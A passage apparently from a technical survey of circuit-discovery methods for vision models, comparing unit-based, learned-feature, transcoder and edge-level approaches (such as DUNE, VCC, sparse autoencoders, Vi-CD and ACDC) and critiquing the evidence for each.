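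*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. It clusters the contributions without labels, using an algorithm that finds the number of groups itself, and divides shared weights among the new units instead of duplicating them. In the example, each unit would get half of the edge weight, giving 7 and 1 on the dog, so no correction is needed. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, accuracy was 84.3% both before and after the split. Six of the seven sparse autoencoders also tested, separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points. DUNE's units also had more coherent top images than the original units or any of the sparse autoencoders' features, according to a score based on the model's own representations.

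The coherence of the new units is the only evidence that the split is correct. Accuracy would also stay the same if the weights were divided at random, because the parts would still add up to the original unit. DUNE splits each unit independently, so several new units may represent the same concept, and a circuit traced through them could contain many near-duplicates.

### Working back from an output class

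Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues to the output units for all 1,000 of AlexNet's classes. They scored each connection by activation times gradient, averaged over images, and found that four images per class were enough for a stable ranking. They then removed the lowest-scoring connections until the circuit's accuracy fell below a threshold.

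A circuit for one class can't classify pictures alone because it gives only one score. The researchers therefore use the circuit's score for the class they are testing and take the other 999 scores from the full network. They count how often the network correctly predicts the class and subtract how often it predicts the class when it isn't there. Without this subtraction, a circuit that always gave a high score would look perfect. They also adjust the class unit's bias, a constant added to its score, because pruning can shift all the scores up or down.

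On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network, and kept roughly half of the connections. An earlier poster about the project, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reported much smaller circuits. Half of the classes needed at most 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's accuracy. Since both results are for the same network, the difference suggests that a class circuit's size depends heavily on the pruning procedure and the stopping rule.

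Moderate pruning even raised accuracy in the poster's results. The median circuit's accuracy peaked at 188% of the full network's, with about 13% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competition between classes, and that pruning removes this interference for a given class. If they also adjusted the bias in these experiments, that could explain part of the rise. Raising one class's score means more of its images are classified correctly, but the full network can't achieve this gain for every class at once.

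Most pairs of class circuits overlapped heavily, though some barely did. Part of the overlap is due to the circuits' size. Two random circuits that each contain half of the connections overlap by about one-third on average, because they share a quarter of all connections and together cover three-quarters.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a class but selects units instead of connections. It cuts images of the class into patches and finds the 50 that most activate the class's output unit. It then uses integrated gradients to score every unit in the layer below on those patches, and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. It repeats this for each kept unit, using that unit's own top 50 patches. The images therefore change as the search moves to earlier layers, for example from whole sharks to fins, whereas CLA uses the same images throughout. Finally, the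 method groups units that respond to similar patches.

They compared this with choosing the 16 units with the largest weights into a given unit. They removed each set of 16 and checked how many of the given unit's top 50 patches stayed the same. In ResNet-50, removing the units chosen by integrated gradients preserved 8.2 percentage points fewer patches, so those units mattered more. In InceptionV1, the difference was only 1.3 points. Large weights are thus a reasonable guide in InceptionV1 when the researcher has already chosen a unit and looks back across a single convolution. This supports the suspicion that the weight baseline on CatFish did badly partly because it lacked a starting unit. Errors may build up over several layers, which would explain why Hamblin and colleagues found weights much less reliable for whole circuits.

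Cao and colleagues also tested whether the chosen units were necessary and sufficient. Removing them from one late layer of InceptionV1 reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. When they removed everything except the chosen units, the network kept far more of its accuracy than when they kept random units. Accuracy fell further when they chose four or eight units per step, but hardly at all with 20 or 24.

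### Growing forward from one image

Kwon and colleagues need only one image and search in the opposite direction, from earlier layers to later ones. They first find the root units, those whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. A root can be in any layer, and each one starts its own circuit.

To extend a circuit, the method sets a unit to zero and measures how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. Each next-layer unit's sensitivity score is its fall divided by the sum of all the falls, with rises counted as zero. If three units fall by 3, fall by 1 and rise by 2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The scores show where a unit's influence goes but not how strong it is, so a unit with hardly any effect on the next layer can still have a link that scores 0.75.

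Each link must also have a high semantic-flow score, which is the share of the first unit's top images that are also among the second unit's top images. If 10 of the first unit's top 50 images are in the second unit's top 50, the score is 0.2. This requirement is meant to remove links between units that affect each other but seem to represent unrelated things.

A link must pass two thresholds. Its sensitivity score must exceed a statistical threshold, which replaces CLA's fixed width and is set from a distribution fitted to the highest scores. Its semantic flow score must exceed the average for the next layer. Each unit reached by a link that passes both becomes a new starting point, and the circuit grows until no more links pass.

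The second requirement can exclude links that matter, because networks build new concepts out of old ones. For example, a car detector may depend on a curve detector whose top images are mostly clocks. If the car detector's top images are all cars and the two units share none, the method would drop the link. It therefore favours links between similar concepts over links that combine parts into a whole. Many of the published examples fit this pattern. In one ResNet-50 circuit for a picture of a peacock, a unit for blue tones leads to units for blue scales and then to units for blue patterns on decorative objects.

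A single picture can produce many circuits. A picture of a scoreboard produced 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. CLA would return one circuit for the same picture, mixing all of these together.

To check whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set all their units to zero and measured the average logit over 100 images. They compared this with removing the same number of units at random, or only from outside the circuits:

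| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random units removed | Units outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In three transformers, removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while removing random units lowered it only to 72.8%.

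These results show that the circuits contain units the networks depend on. But the search starts with units that are unusually active on the image, and removing any set of very active units is likely to do more harm than removing random ones. Comparing against the removal of equally active units outside the circuits would separate the effect of tracing from the effect of choosing active units. Rajaram and colleagues included a baseline of this kind on CatFish.

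Kwon and colleagues also conclude that their circuits are faithful, but they removed only as many units from outside the circuits as the circuits contain, which doesn't test whether the circuits are sufficient.

When the researchers removed or restored links in order of score, CLA did slightly better than their method. They argue that CLA produces one circuit tied to a class, while their method separates the concepts in an image. The test can't show which approach gives better circuits, because it depends only on the ranking of the links.

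They also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for capturing what several images have in common. Relevance may have scored lowest because some circuits represent the background. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate. However, participants judged the units by their top images, and the method had already selected connections between units that share top images. The connections were therefore likely to look appropriate whether or not the network relies on them.

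### One unit per layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for the smallest circuit that crosses a whole network, with one unit from each layer's feed-forward block. They include every layer because of a preliminary experiment on two transformers with nearly the same design but different training. When they scored units one at a time, most of the important units in one model were in layers where the other had few. They argue that information has to pass through every layer, so picking only the highest-scoring units will miss part of the path.

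The method takes an image and its correct label. It measures how the probability of that label responds as all the selected units rise together from zero to their actual activations. If *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the activations, and *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the average gradients along the way, the joint attribution score is

(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + …) × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + …)

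The search is greedy. It picks the first-layer unit with the highest score, then the second-layer unit that gives the highest joint score with the first, and so on to the last layer. It never revises earlier choices, so it can't correct a poor start as CLA can in its later sweeps.

The formula differs from ordinary integrated gradients, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the results (*a*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub> + …). That sum equals the change in probability when the units go from zero to their actual values. The joint score also multiplies each activation by the gradients of the other units, so it can't be interpreted as that change. For one model the average score was 1.0086, which is more than a probability can change.

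The extra terms can also lead the search to pick the wrong unit. Suppose the search has chosen a unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1. In the next layer, one unit has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.05, and another has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0. If the gradients stay constant, the joint scores are (3 + 1) × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.6 and (3 + 5) × (0.1 + 0) = 0.8. The search picks the second unit, which has no effect on the output.

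Even so, the method found more influential units than two alternatives did. One takes the most active unit in each layer, and the other, influence patterns, follows gradients from the input through successive units. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers set the selected units to zero:

| Model | Most active units | Influence patterns | Joint attribution score |
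|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

In ViT-B-16, this means removing 12 of 36,864 units. A fall of 2.4 points is large for so few units, but the model still gets most images right without them. MAE-B-16, which was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, depends far more on individual units.

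Doubling the activations of the selected units instead of removing them raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. This can't be used to improve the models, because the method used the correct label to choose the units.

The same problem affects a test of sufficiency. For each class, the researchers kept the five units per layer that the search selected most often and set all other feed-forward units to zero. In a 12-layer model, accuracy on new images of that class was 54.1%. But the researchers used the class label to choose which units to keep, and those units may push the model towards that class whatever the image shows. Subtracting false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle do, would reveal this. Keeping the most active units instead gave 53.2%, so the joint score added little here.

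The paths carry information about classes. Images of the same class tend to share units at most layers, and classes with similar meanings have similar sets of units. Calling them paths is a little misleading, though, because the score measures the units' combined effect on the output, and a unit in one layer need not affect the unit in the next. CLA has the opposite weakness, since it requires strong links but doesn't measure the units' effect on the output.

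### How the starting point changes the circuit

Starting from a unit gives the clearest test, because a researcher can compare the circuit's activation with the original unit's. But other units may also represent the concept. A circuit for InceptionV1's car detector in mixed4c would explain that unit well but leave out the other units in that layer that CLA found to respond to cars. The choice of images also affects the circuit. For the terrier unit, pruning with 2,000 varied photographs preserves everything the unit does, while pruning with terriers alone preserves only one part of what it does.

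A class is a wider target because its circuit can include anything that affects the class's logit, including background features and features that count against the class. CLA would tend to miss both if its example images showed the object in varied settings, because it averages over those images and leaves out inhibition. A class circuit can also leave out something the network clearly represents but doesn't use for that class.

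With a single image, nothing distinguishes the object from its surroundings. Kwon and colleagues deal with this by keeping the circuits separate. Their method can also look for circuits that several images share, and it found one for wheels across pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Using several images brings the method closer to CLA, which uses a concept set.

The direction of the search matters as much. A backward search from a wheel unit finds the curve and edge units that feed into it, while a forward search finds the vehicle units it feeds into. Both circuits are valid, but they could share only the wheel unit.

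Someone who suspects that a network uses snow to recognise wolves can test this more directly by tracing back from the wolf class than by tracing a circuit from snowy photographs, because snow units should appear in the class circuit only if they affect the wolf logit. Tracing from the class could also reveal a cue that nobody had thought to photograph.

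## Circuits whose nodes are learned features instead of units

The methods described so far can only return units, whether the search starts from snowy photographs or from the wolf class, and a network may have no unit that stands for snow. Suppose that a layer has two units and represents three concepts. A dog produces the activations (2, 0), a boat produces (0, 2) and a car produces (2, 2). Both units are polysemantic, and the car has no unit of its own. Given photographs of cars, CLA would return both units, and ablating them would also stop the network from detecting dogs and boats. InceptionV1 similarly spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Pruning can separate the meanings of one polysemantic unit, but it doesn't combine the parts of a concept that is spread over many units.

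In this example, a car raises both activations in equal proportion, and this direction identifies it. A learned feature is a pattern of this kind that an algorithm finds in a layer's activations. A layer can hold more of these patterns than it has units, provided that few concepts occur at once. This condition matters because a dog and a boat in the same place would produce activations of (2, 2), the same as a car.

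### Clusters of image segments

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) finds such patterns by clustering pieces of images. The user supplies 50 images of a class and chooses which layers to study. Starting from the deepest of these layers, the method groups neighbouring positions with similar activations into segments. It then divides each segment further, using the activations of the layer before. It cuts out every segment, blanks the rest of the image and runs the result through the network again, then averages the activations over all positions to get one list of numbers per segment. For each layer, the method groups these lists into 25 clusters and discards the small ones. The centre of each remaining cluster is a node.

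The edges come from a test between pairs of clusters. Take a "wheel" cluster in one layer and a "wheel on a road" cluster in a later one. The method trains a linear classifier to tell wheel segments from random images by their activations in the earlier layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the wheel direction. For each segment of a wheel on a road, the method checks whether a small step in the wheel direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the "wheel on a road" centre. The edge weight is the share of segments for which it would. (The printed formula uses the gradient of the distance, which is negative when the distance shrinks, so anyone implementing it should reverse the sign.)

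An edge weight of 0.9 therefore means that the step helps for 90% of the segments, even if only slightly. Unlike a CLA score, which measures the size of an influence, the weight measures its consistency. An irrelevant direction would help about half the time, so Kowal and colleagues compare each weight with those from 20 sets of random images and drop any edge whose weight doesn't differ significantly.

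In VGG16, the graph for "tow truck" shows wheels and asphalt combining into a wheel on a road. In the three networks that the researchers analysed layer by layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. They also used the graphs to examine why ResNet-50 mislabelled a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched nodes in the tricycle graph, but the collapsible hood and the background matched nodes in the rickshaw graph.

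The evidence for the nodes is better than the evidence for the edges. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations lowered accuracy on its class faster than subtracting a random direction. For the edges, concepts with stronger average paths to the class also had segments that produced higher class logits when given to the network alone. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not cut an edge to see what changed.

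The drawback of this approach is that a node no longer corresponds to any component of the network. A cluster centre has a value for every unit in the layer, so a researcher can't read its weights or switch it off. Subtracting its direction changes many units at once, including units that other concepts depend on. Circuits are also harder to compare. Researchers can compare two CLA circuits by checking which units they share, but the wheel clusters for tow trucks and minivans have different centres, so someone has to decide whether they are the same node. The method is also slow, taking 15 minutes on average to build a graph of four layers and 36 hours for a graph of all layers.

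### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

A sparse autoencoder learns one set of directions from a large collection of images, so the same features are available for every class. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the activation of the corresponding feature. The encoder weights compute the feature activations from *x*, and the decoder weights hold the directions. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains several times more directions than there are units. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its approximation, plus a penalty on the total feature activation. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature activations.

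In the two-unit example, a dictionary might contain directions of length 1 for the dog, (1, 0), the boat, (0, 1), and the car, (0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct the activations (2, 2) from the dog and boat features at 2 each, for a total of 4, or from the car feature alone at 2.83. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty favours the car because its total is lower. This choice is right as long as cars are more common than dogs in boats.

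Features found this way also seem to match human concepts better than clusters do. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned without labels, outperformed k-means clustering on almost all measures of agreement with labelled concepts. Kowal and colleagues use k-means to form their nodes.

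In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, using 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs. In one of these layers, mixed3b, the known curve detectors leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and no single unit responds strongly to curves in those gaps. Gorton tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves that earlier researchers had used to test the units. Some features matched known curve units, and others responded to the orientations in the gaps, which the network represents through combinations of units.

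The features also split some polysemantic units. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each respond to one orientation and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder. In autoencoders trained with a heavier penalty, it became weaker and the other two became stronger, which supports this. This change also means that the list of nodes depends on a training setting.

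A dictionary can also have gaps. Gorton first trained a dictionary on only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, the one with 5-by-5 filters. When she later trained on the whole layer, many features involved several branches, and even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its weight on the 5-by-5 branch. Gorton presents the results as examples, not a systematic survey.

### One curve feature or many

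Orientation varies continuously, so any fixed number of curve detectors divides it arbitrarily. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning directions in groups, called blocks. The method keeps the few blocks with the largest norms and lets all the directions within them vary freely. A block's norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety it is. For example, a two-dimensional curve block might have the values (5, 0) for a curve at one orientation and (0, 5) for a curve at another, with a norm of 5 in both cases.

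When Fel and colleagues applied this to InceptionV1, they found a single block that responded to curves at every orientation. Each unit or ordinary sparse feature covers only part of this range. The block had 16 dimensions, but 89% of its variance came from three patterns, which repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees as the curve rotates. They use the 180-degree pattern to explain why some curve units don't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down.

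A test of whether blocks recover real structure used artificial activations, made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder explained about 53%. In DINOv3, the average block used between two and four dimensions, even when it had room for 16. This suggests that many visual concepts vary internally in ways that a single direction can't capture.

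This changes what the curve circuits should look like, though the hand-found versions aren't wrong, since each curve unit does respond to its own range of orientations. The researchers who traced those circuits had already described the units as rotated copies of one design, and a block would merge the copies into one node. The edges would then be more complicated, because a circle detector needs differently oriented curves at different points around the circle. A single score for the link from "curve" to "circle" would leave out most of what the connection does.

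### Circuits of sparse features in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to trace whole circuits. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of three vision transformers (DINOv2, CLIP and a model trained on labelled images). In every layer, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than units in blind ratings. The researchers then labelled 6,600 features by hand. Early features respond to colours and lines, and later ones to things like animals' foreheads. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and include features for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects.

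The search resembles CLA's backward sweep, but it starts from a class logit. It keeps the *k* features in the last layer that contribute most to the logit, then the *k* features in the layer before with the strongest total links to those, and so on. The score for a link from feature *u* to feature *d* is

(effect of *d* on the logit) × (effect of *u* on *d*) × (*u* − median of *u*)

The first two factors are gradients. Subtracting the median gives a feature at its usual level a score of 0, which solves CLA's problem with units that are active on almost every image. The researchers also corrected the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

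They tested sufficiency on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over a range of circuit sizes. The table gives the share of the class logit's margin that the circuits preserved:

| Model | Circuits of units | Circuits of learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

The gradient correction helped the circuits of units a lot in the first model but hardly at all in CLIP. Without it, they preserved 26.3% in the first model, 26.7% in DINOv2 and 30.2% in CLIP. The test of necessity was less informative, because removing the feature circuits destroyed nearly all of the margin, but removing random features also destroyed 78% to 90% of it. Random removal probably did so much damage because the test removes features from every layer at once.

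### Transcoders and why their edges are nearly linear

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder imitates the computation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, put the difference this way: an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. If MLP(*x*) is the block's output and TC(*x*) is the transcoder's, training minimises

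‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖²

while allowing only a small number of features to be active. Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

This makes the links between features easy to calculate. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a later feature receives the sum of what all earlier features have written. Suppose feature *s* has activation *z* and a later feature *t* reads the stream. The contribution of *s* to *t* is

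*z* × (*d<sub>s</sub>* · *e<sub>t</sub>*)

If *z* is 3, *d<sub>s</sub>* is (1, 0, 2) and *e<sub>t</sub>* is (0.5, 1, 1), the dot product is 2.5 and the contribution is 7.5. Doubling *z* doubles the contribution, so activation times gradient gives the exact contribution here, without the errors that thresholds and saturation cause between ordinary units.

The formula also separates structural from functional connectivity. The dot product is structural because it depends only on the trained vectors, so it is the same for every image. Multiplying it by the activation, which depends on the image, gives functional connectivity. Because any later layer can read what *s* wrote, the formula covers links that skip layers, which CLA would miss in a transformer.

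The links are only nearly linear because the calculation assumes that *t* stays among the active features, that the normalisation before each block keeps the same scale, and, for links that pass through attention heads, that the heads keep attending to the same patches. A large intervention can break any of these assumptions. The transcoder also misses part of the block's output. Yang and colleagues include the missing part in the circuit as a separate error node so that the contributions still add up, but nobody can say what an error node represents.

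Transcoder circuits usually end at an output, but in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace them back from a concept's direction in the residual stream of language models. This is closer to Rajaram and colleagues' definition of a circuit.

### How CLIP recognises abstract concepts

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise concepts that can't be photographed directly. An icon for "angry", for example, might show a red face and flames. The researchers suspected that the models detect concrete things such as fire and use them to recognise the abstract concept. This is a form of metonymy, in which one thing stands for a related thing.

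The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced a separate circuit for each of 10 icons per concept. The transcoders had 49,152 features per layer, of which 1,024 could be active for each patch. For CLIP, the search starts at the logit for the concept's name and follows only positive links backward, so it leaves out inhibition, as CLA does. DINOv2 has no text to compare images with, so the researchers used targets such as the average representation of a concept's icons.

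The method ranks the features by giving the logit one unit of credit and passing it backward. Each feature divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to the strength of the links. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to the logit, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. CLIP circuits contained 162 features on average, with a range of 16 to 643.

A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and the researchers named each feature after the visible things that best matched its activation. Features for colours and shapes received the most credit throughout CLIP, while the share for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. For icons containing written words, the route was different, running from simple shapes to features for text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which was not trained on captions. Human judges found a specific relation between the concrete thing and the abstract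 concept in 74.6% of the strong links they could classify, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. They judged 45.6% of the strong links to be metonymic.

To test whether CLIP uses these circuits, the researchers added random noise to the features with the most credit. Fairly strong noise on features that carried half the credit reduced the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold. At the strongest noise level, disturbing more and more of the circuit raised the model's error, measured as negative log-likelihood, by 1.45 to 3.40. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.006.

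That gap is very large, but a random sample of features is a weak control. About 95% of the features are inactive on any given image, so most sampled features probably play no part in recognising the icon. Equally active features outside the circuit would be a better control, as they would have been for Kwon and colleagues' circuits.

Ding and colleagues also ran the test of sufficiency that CLA lacks. Keeping only the circuit did no better than keeping a random set of features. They then restored other features, starting with the most active:

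| What they kept | Share of the original logit |
|---|---|
| Circuit and 3% of outside features | 50% |
| Circuit and 4% of outside features | 98% |
| Control conditions, also at 4% | 22–24% |

When they kept a random set instead of the circuit, the logit never recovered, even after they restored all the features outside the circuit. They conclude that the circuit is a necessary backbone that needs only a small addition, but the addition may not be small. If the percentages refer to all the features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600 features, nearly 150 times as many as in an average circuit. Since only about 29,500 features are active on an average image, that would be most of the active ones. The circuit would then be an important part of the computation but would not come close to explaining it.

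### Where transcoders fail to replace the network

A transcoder circuit explains the original network only as well as the transcoders imitate it. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, replacing all 12 of CLIP's feed-forward blocks with transcoders lowered accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the altered model gave the same answer as the original on only 90.2% of images, so some predictions became correct while others became wrong.

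In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured where such replacements lose accuracy. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the predicted output of its own block and every later block, so a single feature can represent a concept that persists through the network, instead of a separate copy in each layer. The researchers trained these transcoders on two versions of CLIP with three image datasets. On average, the predictions explained between 85% and 95% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. On one dataset, the best type of transcoder explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

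They then replaced the blocks and let each transcoder work from the output of the ones before it, so that errors could build up. CLIP processes a summary token along with the image patches, and it compares only the summary token's final state with the captions. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, where the original model scored 80.4%:

| Blocks replaced | Cross-layer, summary token only | Cross-layer, all tokens | Ordinary transcoders, all tokens |
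|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing the blocks for the summary token alone does almost no damage, but this is a mild test because the original blocks still process every patch and the summary token can collect their results through attention. The damage comes from replacing the blocks for patches in early layers, where a circuit for a visual concept has to begin. Cross-layer transcoders were no better than ordinary ones here, but they have the advantage of showing how much each earlier layer contributes to a later one.

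Accuracy also depends on how active features are limited. In the version of CLIP with smaller patches, replacing everything lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with one method and 13.6 with another. Fidelity also trades off against simplicity. Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 128 active features per token in most of these tests. Ding and colleagues allowed 1,024, which may partly explain why their replacement lost so little accuracy.

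In a few cases, the replacement made CLIP more accurate. On CIFAR-100, for example, one version's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 67.2%. This is useful if the goal is a better classifier, but a faithful copy would have reproduced the original's mistakes.

### Are units good enough after all?

The case for learned features is that people find them easier to interpret than units in vision transformers, and that they revealed curve detectors missing from the catalogue of units. But much of the evidence that units make poor circuits may come from choosing the wrong units.

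Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One of them, Sarah Schwettmann, also worked on CLA. They point out that earlier comparisons measured feed-forward blocks at their output, where the hidden units have already been mixed together and nothing makes the individual coordinates meaningful. Each hidden unit passes through a non-linear function separately, which makes concepts more likely to align with individual units.

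They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on choosing between singular and plural verbs. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Features from sparse autoencoders still did slightly better, until the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the network's non-linear parts as linear when computing gradients and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, hidden units matched the learned features. About 200 units were almost perfectly faithful, and removing them almost completely eliminated the behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on this result by searching for groups of units that support recurring behaviours.

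The same objection may apply to vision. In the residual replacement study, the "units" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which are also mixtures. If so, the gap between 32% and 82% in CLIP is weak evidence about the hidden units that count as units here. The objection is less relevant to InceptionV1, where researchers have always studied channels after the non-linearity and many units are interpretable.

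A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues show that a few hundred units can control a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what each unit does, which is difficult for units in vision transformers. Their result also comes from language models, so it doesn't show that hidden units in CLIP or DINOv2 would perform as well.

There are several objections to learned features. One is reconstruction error, which puts part of the computation into uninterpretable error nodes. Another is splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several features. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. A "dog" feature might stay inactive on terriers because a "terrier" feature already covers them, and a circuit traced from pictures of terriers would then seem not to involve dogs. Units have none of these problems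 because they are the parts that the network computes with. DUNE, which splits units without changing the network's output, also avoids reconstruction error, although it may still produce duplicates.

The compute needed to train a dictionary is a weaker objection for vision models of moderate size. Ding and colleagues used about 80 GPU-hours to train transcoders for both of their models, and 240 more for the analysis. But following a network through training, or comparing it with a fine-tuned copy, may require a new dictionary for each version of the network, whereas CLA needs only the network and the example images.

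Searching a dictionary can take more computation than training it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) states that large dictionaries make intervention-based methods impractical. A feed-forward block in a CLIP model of the size that Ding and colleagues used has 3,072 hidden units, while their transcoders have 49,152 features per layer. That is 16 times as many nodes and 256 times as many possible links between two layers. Transcoders partly offset this because a dot product gives the strength of each direct link, but checking the links by ablation still takes far more computation than it would with units.

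## Tracing connections between components in vision transformers

A vision transformer has tens of thousands of units, and its transcoders can have hundreds of thousands of features, which is too many to patch every link between them. But if each attention head and each feed-forward block is treated as one component, a mid-sized model has only about 150, few enough to test every connection.

Every head and block adds its output to the residual stream, where any later component can read it. Five important components in five different layers therefore have ten possible connections, and a list of the components doesn't show which ones the network uses. An early head might influence the class logit directly, through a block several layers later, or both.

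Edges also help distinguish tasks that reuse the same components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For any two tasks, the circuits' node overlap was at least about 0.25, while their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Part of this gap is expected by chance, because a network has far more edges than nodes, so two small sets of edges are less likely to overlap.

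In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues introduced Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which adapts earlier work on language models to find circuits of edges in vision transformers. They present it as the first method to do so. The residual replacement study had already linked learned features in these models, but Vi-CD is new in that its edges connect the transformer's own heads and blocks.

### Removing edges one at a time

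Vi-CD is based on ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. A researcher supplies prompts that produce some behaviour, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backward from the output:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Choose the node nearest the output and one of the edges into it. Replace the signal on that edge with its value on the matching prompt.
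3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the altered model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges removed so far, which matters when edges are redundant. In the earlier OR example, car = min(1, wheel + window), removing the wheel edge first does no harm, so ACDC drops it. The car unit then depends entirely on the window, so ACDC keeps that edge. ACDC therefore finds one of the two edges, depending on the order of the tests, whereas testing each edge in the intact network would find neither. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case.

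ACDC's results also depend on what it replaces activations with. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs. It also tends to miss attention heads that make the right answer less likely. On the name-completion task, it found none of these heads when Conmy and colleagues measured the difference between two logits. When they used KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

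### Estimating the effect of every edge from gradients

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all their effects together. Let *z<sub>u</sub>* be the output of component *u* on the normal prompt and *z′<sub>u</sub>* its output on the matching one. The score for the edge from *u* to *v* is

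(*z′<sub>u</sub>* − *z<sub>u</sub>*) · ∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L*

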